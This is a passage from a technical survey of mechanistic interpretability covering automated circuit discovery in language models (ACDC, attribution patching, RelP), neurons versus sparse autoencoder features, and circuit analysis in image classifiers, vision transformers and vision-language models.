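Sutter and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that patching can create an illusion by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect of its own is not necessarily a fault, since a model's real representation of a variable may lie partly along it. This is a fair point about geometry, but it doesn't show that Llama relies on the carry variable, because Llama adds almost as well without that variable.

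## Automatic search for circuits in language models

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of their GPT-2 circuit by hand, deciding after each round of path patching which connections to test next. Larger models have far too many connections for that, so researchers have automated the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a score that measures it, then chooses the level of detail, such as heads and layers or single neurons. Finally, the researcher patches connections one at a time, keeping only those that matter. Conmy and colleagues automated only the last step, and later search methods have mostly done the same.

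### Removing one connection at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. The search starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take one edge into the current node and replace the activation it carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt.
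2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now are from those of the intact model.
3. If removing this edge increased the distance by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node towards the input.

The distance is the KL divergence,

D = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the intact model and the pruned one give to token t. If the intact model splits its prediction 80% to 20% between two words and the pruned one splits it 60% to 40%, D is 0.09.

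Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained by hand. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

The search requires one test per edge, so a very small model takes 32,000 tests, each over a whole set of prompts. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Searching neuron by neuron takes even more tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching needs a separate run for each.

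ACDC is also sensitive to choices people make before running it. One measure of its success is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the search perfectly separates the edges of the hand-found circuit from the rest. On the war sentences, this area was 0.853 when ACDC used the KL divergence and 0.461 when it used the task's own score. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which is usually the cruder choice.

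ACDC tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. It also misses backup routes. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit includes only one of the model's two routes.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and m(a) the model's score when the component has activation a and everything else about the input stays the same. For a small change, a smooth function is almost a straight line:

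m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a)·∇m(a)

The gradient ∇m(a) records how fast the score changes as each coordinate of a changes. Subtracting m(a) leaves the attribution score:

attribution = (a′ − a)·∇m(a)

Suppose a head's output is (1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 4) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (3, −0.5). The attribution score is −1 × 3 + 2 × (−0.5) = −4, so patching the head should lower the logit difference by about 4. One forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to measure how each weight affects the error, gives every gradient. Three passes are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each component in the model.

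Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and kept those with the largest scores. On two of three tasks, the method matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. On a small model, however, its estimates agreed poorly with exact patching, with an R² of 0.27. A search can evidently find most of the right edges while misestimating the size of their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

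### Where the straight line goes wrong

The estimate relies on the slope at one point, so it can be far off when the change is large. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. On the original prompt s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt s is −2 and the weight is 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so a straight-line estimate gives a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that this makes the estimate too low for many important queries and keys. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that.

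Cancellation can also hide a component. If its direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which breaks up the cancellation. The KL divergence, which worked well for ACDC, is useless here because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient at that point is zero for every component.

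How large are the errors in practice? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They traced most of it to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the nonlinearity at the patched component. With δ = a′ − a, the next term in the expansion is

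½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. One extra backward pass gives this term without computing the whole matrix. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a warning score. On the Mary-and-John task, exact patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 seventh, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. The warning score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

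The correction helps a lot on some tasks but very little on others. When Zhang and Wang applied it in five small steps to Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 20% to 4% on the Mary-and-John task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. In one small model, a single large step doubled the error. Exact patching is still the safer way to confirm the few components that a search ranks highest.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

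Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining which inputs a network relies on, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the way:

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a)·∫₀¹ ∇m(a + α(a′ − a)) dα

The integral is exact for a single component, but a computer approximates it by averaging gradients at several points. In the attention example, the slopes at s = 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111. Multiplying this average by the change in s, −8, gives −0.89, close to the true value of −0.88.

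However, each point along the path needs another backward pass, and doing this separately for each head soon becomes impractical. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers therefore usually move many activations along the path together, which takes much less compute but no longer isolates one component.

RelP, or relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but compute the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the current prompt, but its nonlinear operations have become linear:

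- Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- The nonlinearity SiLU computes xσ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant.
- RelP treats each head's attention weights as constants.

At x = 2, for instance, σ(x) is 0.88 and SiLU outputs 1.76. With the frozen slope, x gets a credit of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. The true slope is 1.09, which would give x a credit of 2.18, more than the output. The usual gradient calculation also assigns too much credit when a model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but each signal gets a credit of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 12.

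For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Freezing the attention weights makes the estimate ignore any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit work.

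| Method | Passes for each pair of prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | Misses backups and parts that oppose the answer |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | Flat curves and cancelling effects |
| Integrated gradients | One backward pass per step, often 5 or 10 steps | Cost |
| RelP | Two forward, one backward | Ignores changes in where heads attend |

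### Scoring the circuit that comes out

A ranked list of components becomes a circuit once someone decides where to cut it off. Researchers then test the circuit as a whole, most often with two ratios. Let m(M) be the score of the full model, m(C) the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(M∖C) the score when the circuit itself is ablated, and m(∅) the score when everything is ablated:

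Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.2. The two need not add up to 1. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness and a completeness of 1, because the model does equally well with that route alone or without it. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

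Any search can reach a high faithfulness if the circuit is large enough. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the edges, one of the benchmark's scores is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

so 0 is best, and circuits made of random edges score about 0.7. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, all with fixed counterfactual prompts.

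A version of integrated gradients that moves from one prompt's input to the other's did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching of every edge often did worse than its approximations. With Qwen-2.5 on the Mary-and-John sentences, it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing hundreds at once.

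Arora and colleagues later added RelP for Llama-3.1 8B and describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but in their table it averages 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching. The components in that table are whole heads and layers, and RelP's advantage may matter more for single neurons. Not relying on a single run can also improve scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark.

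### Sparse autoencoders and the case against neurons

All these methods can search among any set of units, and for several years many researchers thought neurons were the wrong ones. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation vector x as a longer list of features f:

f = g(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here g is a nonlinearity that leaves most features at zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. The difference, x − x̂, is the error term. A typical SAE for Llama-3.1 8B has about 33,000 features at each place where researchers apply it, eight times the number of coordinates in x.

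Results on subject-verb agreement seemed to justify the effort of using SAE features. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

### Two hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons had used the wrong neurons. An MLP layer in Llama-3.1 8B computes 14,336 activations, h, and then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to get an output of 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream:

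m = W_down h

Earlier work treated the coordinates of m as the neurons, but each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of activations. The entries of h come directly after the nonlinearity, so they are more likely to align with single concepts.

The test used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues paired each sentence with a counterfactual version that switches the correct verb between singular and plural. For each kind, they ranked units on 300 training pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 held-out pairs. They set all units of the same type outside the circuit to their mean and used the logit difference between the two verb forms as the score.

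With integrated gradients, circuits made from h were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from m, but still somewhat larger than those made from SAE features. With RelP, circuits made from h were as small as those made from SAE features. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Results were broadly similar for two Gemma models and for a version of the search that used only the original sentences, with zero in place of the counterfactual activation.

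This is good evidence that a small set of neurons carries most of what Llama's MLP layers contribute to agreement, but it is less useful as a wiring diagram. When Arora and colleagues searched for connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read. The sentences also come from templates, which make it easy to line up the same word in every example, and agreement is one of the most regular behaviours in language.

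### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features are also hard to connect across layers. A feature in one layer affects a feature in the next through an MLP with thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the text. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored using transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Its features connect to one another through fixed weights.

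Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Putting it in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a given prompt, researchers also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation, as in RelP. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

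effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The attribution graph shows these effects. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes them for every active feature, input token and error node. An error node represents whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives a total input of 5, of which 3 comes from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error node. Nine-tenths of its input then comes from features that researchers can interpret. To make the graph small enough to follow, researchers prune weak edges and group features with similar roles into supernodes.

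### From Dallas to Austin

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. Both routes give the right answer, so behaviour alone doesn't show which one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues found the intermediate step in an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with separate groups of features for the city, the state and the capital.

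Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the plain neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind. For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers then chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with a different kind of unit.

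They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. Surprisingly, scaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

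The best reason to believe in the "Texas" step is that two such different methods agree on it. But the neuron version still relied heavily on human selection. The 23 neurons are 9% of those the search returned, and the researchers had also excluded 12 others by hand. Some of the labels fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" responds mainly to words ending in "un". The multiplier also varied from group to group, and the larger values probably pushed neurons outside their normal range. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the same division of labour across the field, with algorithms locating circuits and people still doing most of the explaining.

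### Neurons or learned features

Using neurons as the units of a circuit requires no extra training and leaves nothing out. SAEs and transcoders need a large extra training run for every model, and another if the model changes. Their error terms, the part that no feature explains, are a more serious worry. In the Pythia-70M experiments that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated, removing the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs severely damaged the model's performance, so that performance depended on information the features missed. A cross-layer transcoder could also reproduce a layer's output in fewer steps than the model takes. An early feature can write to many later layers, so it might directly supply what the model computes in two steps. This would be especially misleading for a question like the one about Dallas.

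The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues also gives learned features little support. In another part, they looked for the variable that records which of four answers to a science question is correct, and swapped it between prompts. Averaged over layers in Gemma-2 2B, the swap had the predicted effect 76% of the time with distributed alignment search, 63% with the vector's own coordinates, and 54% with SAE features. The coordinates here are mostly positions in the residual stream, where SAEs should have outperformed them most easily.

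The argument for learned features is that people can understand them. A feature that fires on mentions of Texas is easier to interpret in a circuit diagram than several neurons that each fire on several things. Arora and colleagues accept that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. However, interpretable features can make a method look better than it is, since SAEs also produce plausible features when researchers train them on networks with random weights.

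On present evidence, neurons are the sensible place to start a search for circuits, and anyone proposing a new kind of learned feature should show that it works better than neurons. Features are still useful for suggesting what a group of neurons has in common. Whichever units researchers choose, they should run the ablations that test the circuit on the original model, because a replacement model can be easy to understand but inaccurate.

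### Training models with fewer connections

Circuits are easier to find in models with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit could read from and write to only a few others. They then pruned these models and ordinary dense ones to the smallest circuits that could still do a set of simple tasks. When the models had a similar overall training loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

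*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained one at a time, which was not true of Pythia-70M, the dense model used for comparison.

These results concern models built for study. Sparse training makes models easier to understand but somewhat less capable, and it can't simplify a model that already exists. To reach existing models, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. A researcher could then find a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. The sparse model is then another kind of replacement model, and the quality of the bridges limits how much researchers can learn from it about the original.

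## Circuits in vision and vision-language models

Researchers traced circuits in image classifiers before they looked for them in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, and argued that a person can read small algorithms directly from its weights. Their approach relied on how convolutional networks process images, so it doesn't transfer easily to transformers.

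Tuning curves are easy to measure with images because images, unlike text, can vary continuously. An experimenter can turn a line by half a degree, whereas a prompt changes by at least one token. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) varied the angle and curvature of artificial arcs in tiny steps. The best arc raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But changes that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a tuning curve with one point every ten degrees could miss large swings.

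Minimal counterfactuals are much harder to make for images than for text. Changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" leaves the rest of a prompt unchanged, but replacing a dog with a cat in a photograph also changes the outline, the shadow and which parts of the background are visible, and any of these could alter the model's answer. Early work on classifiers mostly avoided the problem by reading weights or ablating units, neither of which needs a second image.

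### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The weight between two neurons in a convolutional network depends on their relative position. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, the weights from one earlier neuron to one later neuron therefore form a small grid of numbers, which a researcher can display as a picture. A positive number at the top of the grid means that the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one fires near the top of the later neuron's window. The picture means little unless the researcher already knows what the earlier neuron responds to, so she has to record its responses first.

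Olah's group examined neurons in layer 3b that respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. These neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. When a simpler curve detector responds to the same orientation as the 3b neuron, the positive weights in the 5×5 grid of weights connecting them form an arc. At each point along the arc, a short piece of curve at the matching angle excites the 3b neuron. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so they inhibit it.

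A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Suppose the grid has five important points. Let sᵢ be the activation at point i of the early detector for the same orientation, and oᵢ that of the detector for the opposite one:

a = max(0, Σsᵢ − Σoᵢ − 3)

A matching arc makes every s equal to 1 and every o equal to 0, so the activation is 2. A straight line that half-activates the matching detectors gives 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which the nonlinearity turns into 0. A tangled texture that fully activates both kinds of detector also gives 0, but without the inhibitory weights it would give 2, and the neuron would respond to it as strongly as to the matching arc.

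Given these weights, the neuron should respond to one orientation and stop responding as the curve turns away from it. When Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, its activation fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also found that the neurons that receive input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade version of the circuit with the trained neurons and found that they responded similarly to artificial arcs across a range of radii and orientations.

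Such tests can't rule out that the neuron sometimes fires for something else. To look for other causes, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 379 in layer 3b. The strongest activations came from clear curves, but strong activations are rare. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that he had missed. Those curves plausibly explain why the neuron fired, but they are weaker evidence than the blind labels because he found them with a tool that highlights what excited the neuron.

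### Windows above wheels

The same method works on some more complex neurons. Unit 447 in layer 4c, the car detector, gets its strongest inputs from three neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so an upside-down car should excite it less than an upright one, even though both contain the same parts.

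In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah's group took this as evidence of superposition, because the network had a dedicated car detector and then mixed its signal with other signals.

Reading weights becomes less reliable when many small connections matter. *Zoom In* and *Visualizing Weights* concentrate on the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones. They also warn that multiplying weights to connect neurons two layers apart can hide a real connection. Suppose an early neuron excites detector A with weight 1 and inhibits detector B with weight −1, and both detectors excite a later neuron with weight 1. The products along the two paths add up to 0, which suggests no connection. But if only A is active on one image and only B on another, the early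 neuron raises the later one's activation on the first image and lowers it on the second. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in neurons that detect object boundaries.

### Removing snow and adding doors

Ablation tests whether such detectors matter for the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a separate program to mark objects in images, then labelled each unit with the object that best overlapped the regions where the unit was most active. One unit detected aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as airfields and hangars.

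They then set units in the last convolutional layer to zero and tested how well the classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which random guessing is 50% accurate. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
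| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last two rows are strong evidence that the 20 units are necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient within their layer, while the other scenes barely depend on them. Bau and colleagues chose the units on training images and tested them on new ones. Removing the 20 most important units for each of the other scenes had a similar effect: accuracy on the chosen scene fell to 53.0% on average. Replacing a unit's output with zero is also more natural here than in a language model's residual stream, because an object detector that follows a nonlinearity often outputs zero when the object is absent.

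Bau and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on an image generator, whose units help draw objects instead of detecting them. In a network trained to generate pictures of churches, removing 20 units associated with trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The pictures remained realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Forcing 20 door units to a high value at a chosen spot made the network draw a door whose size and style suited the building. The same stimulation almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. These units' effect therefore depends on the activity around them, so an experimenter who had stimulated them only in the sky would have concluded that they did nothing.

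### Finding visual circuits automatically

Bau's method finds important units but not how they connect. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, search for both, starting from a few images of a concept. For neuron m in one layer and neuron n in the next, they compute

score(m → n) = |aₘ| × ∂‖n‖ / ∂aₘ

where aₘ is the activation of m and ‖n‖ is the overall size of n's activations across the image. The score resembles the attribution scores used on language models, but measures the effect on a later neuron instead of on the output. The algorithm averages the scores over the images and picks the k neurons in each layer with the highest totals. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons that connect only weakly to the current selection, until the selection stops changing.

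With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, the search found unit 447 and the three neurons that Olah's group had connected to it by hand. It also found other neurons that respond to cars.

To test whether such circuits affect the output, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each pairing two objects from a set of ten. A picture of a tabby cat and pyjamas, for instance, belongs to the class "tabby-pajama". Cutting the circuit for one object should harm every class that contains the object and no others, and the results largely matched this prediction. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the model gave roughly equal scores to all the classes that include a loafer when shown a sports car with a loafer.

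Cutting neurons chosen by the size of their weights had almost no effect, about the same as cutting random ones. This result qualifies the early InceptionV1 work by showing that weights alone are a poor way to choose neurons for an intervention, since a large weight has little effect if the earlier neuron rarely fires. It doesn't refute the curve and car circuits, which Olah's group supported with other evidence.

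CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone adds the words "green traffic light" to the picture. When the team removed the circuit that responds to text, CLIP's accuracy on such pictures rose from 3% to 87%.

Other researchers start with the whole network and prune it. According to *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), Hamblin and colleagues automated the discovery of visual circuits this way in 2022. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that in AlexNet, an older classifier, 5% of the connections are enough for a typical category to keep 85% of its original score on the paper's measure of function. Visual circuits, like those in language models, can evidently be much smaller than the whole network.

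### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The attention pattern determines which patches exchange information, and it changes with every image, so there is no fixed grid of weights to read. The number of tokens is also a problem, because an image produces hundreds of patches, while most circuit studies of language models use prompts of a few words.

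Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, simplify the network in two ways. They replace the residual stream at each layer with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features plus an error term, leaving out attention heads and MLP layers as separate parts of the diagram. They also average each feature over all patches. To find a circuit, they estimate the importance of the connection from feature u to a later feature d as

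I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where m is the score for the correct class and u₀ is the median activation of u. They select the k most important features in the last layer. In the layer before, they select the k features with the strongest connections to those already chosen, and continue like this back to the input. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so they also apply a correction to them.

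The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits on 1,500 photographs, combined over a range of circuit sizes. The three models are ViT, a standard classifier; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP.

| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| SAE features, uncorrected gradients | 74% | 64% | 52% |
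| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94% | 85% | 82% |

Completeness was also nearly perfect, at 0.004 or less for all three models. However, removing a random set of features already gave a completeness of 0.10 to 0.22, so these networks are easy to disrupt, and faithfulness is the more informative test here.

The advantage of features over neurons doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' results on Llama, which used neurons inside the MLP layers. Kim and colleagues work in the residual stream, so their neurons are presumably its coordinates. Until someone tests MLP neurons in a vision transformer, we have little reason to think that images specifically require SAEs.

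In ViT, features for colour contrast feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for the colour green appear in the early layers, features for round shapes in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. People wrote these descriptions, and the diagrams show only the top few features. One circuit, which detects the left side of an object, relies on an error term that nobody can interpret.

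The researchers also tested whether a circuit could help correct a known fault. Photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and in the circuit a graffiti feature contributed to the "freight car" score. They found similar features for six other classes, using one image per class, and ablated them. The model became better at separating real members of a class from pictures with only the misleading feature, with its score on this measure rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analyses each class's entire training set reached 0.917, so the ablations achieved about 80% of that improvement. Earlier work had already identified the seven classes as faulty, so the result doesn't show that the circuits would reveal an unsuspected fault.

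All of this assumes that SAE features are a suitable description of the model. Harvard CRISP's *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence* suggests that each token in DINOv2 may instead be a weighted mixture of a few extreme cases, or archetypes. If so, an SAE could still reconstruct the activations well while splitting them into the wrong parts. A newer method, in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), patches the connections between the model's own components instead of using SAEs. This requires counterfactual images, which the method makes by removing evidence of the object while trying to keep the image looking natural.

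### Corrupting a picture

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so researchers can corrupt either the question or the image. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted activation patching to BLIP. BLIP first encodes the image, then passes information from it to the question's tokens through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image.

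They asked BLIP about colours, which it names correctly 80% of the time, and corrupted the image by multiplying all 577 of its patch vectors by random noise. They then restored the clean activation of one question token at one layer and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Restoring the activation had much effect only at the last of the question encoder's 12 layers.

This could mean that BLIP doesn't combine the image with the question until the end. Palit and colleagues also suggest that the last layers may override earlier ones, and the experiment's design makes this likely. If a researcher repairs a token in layer 5, cross-attention in the later layers still reads the corrupted image and can undo the repair. The noise was also extreme, with a multiplier whose mean was 1 and standard deviation was 5, so the expected square of each value was 26 times the original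 square.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of real photographs instead of noise, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. With these pairs, patching BLIP's MLP layers had effects in the middle of the network, whereas with noise the effects had appeared only at the end. The results also resembled those from corrupting the text by swapping words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* favors real swaps over noise, and this preference therefore seems to hold for images too.

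Paired photographs are not minimal pairs, however, because the grass, lighting and camera angle also differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders recognise objects whatever the background, but the classifier that used noodles as evidence for a wok is a reason for caution. They also had an image generator repaint one part of a photograph, for example to move a man from sand to a chair. This kept more of the picture constant and gave similar results, but the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers. *V-SEAM* (2025) makes more targeted edits, changing an attribute, an object or a relation between objects before patching.

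Another solution is to keep the image fixed and change the prompt. For a picture of a blue banana, one prompt might ask for the colour in the picture and another might ask what colour bananas usually are. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches activations in both directions between two such runs. Because the image is identical, any difference must come from how the model selects between the visual information and what it learned in training. But the method misses any component that processes the image in the same way under both prompts.

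*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding it to every visual token in four families of models, partly because these models take in images differently. Some insert image vectors directly among the text tokens, others translate them first with a small network, and Llama-3.2-Vision uses separate cross-attention layers. Noise on the visual tokens is easy to apply in all of these models, but the BLIP results are a good reason to repeat at least some of the tests with real or edited images.

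### Where image and text meet

A model's architecture strongly affects where it combines visual and textual information. In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues found three cross-attention heads with large effects across all their tasks, but only one mattered both when they corrupted the image and when they corrupted the text. This head, in layer 3, links words to the parts of the picture they describe. For example, it attended to the mouth when the question was about anger.

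LLaVA, which places image tokens in the same sequence as the text, had seven such heads between layers 16 and 31. None of them linked words to objects in the same way. They mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. These descriptions come from maps of where the heads attend, so they are less well supported than the claim that the heads matter, which was tested by patching.

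*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that this combination fails in the middle and late cross-attention layers of models that generate text. In models like CLIP, which encode the image and the caption separately and then compare them, it found the failures near the end of the encoders.

### The same task in words and pictures

The patching procedure carries over from language models almost unchanged. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies the same difference between patched and corrupted scores to models that control robots. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle, because a model with 32 layers and 577 image tokens would need 18,464 runs to cover the image for a single pair of inputs.

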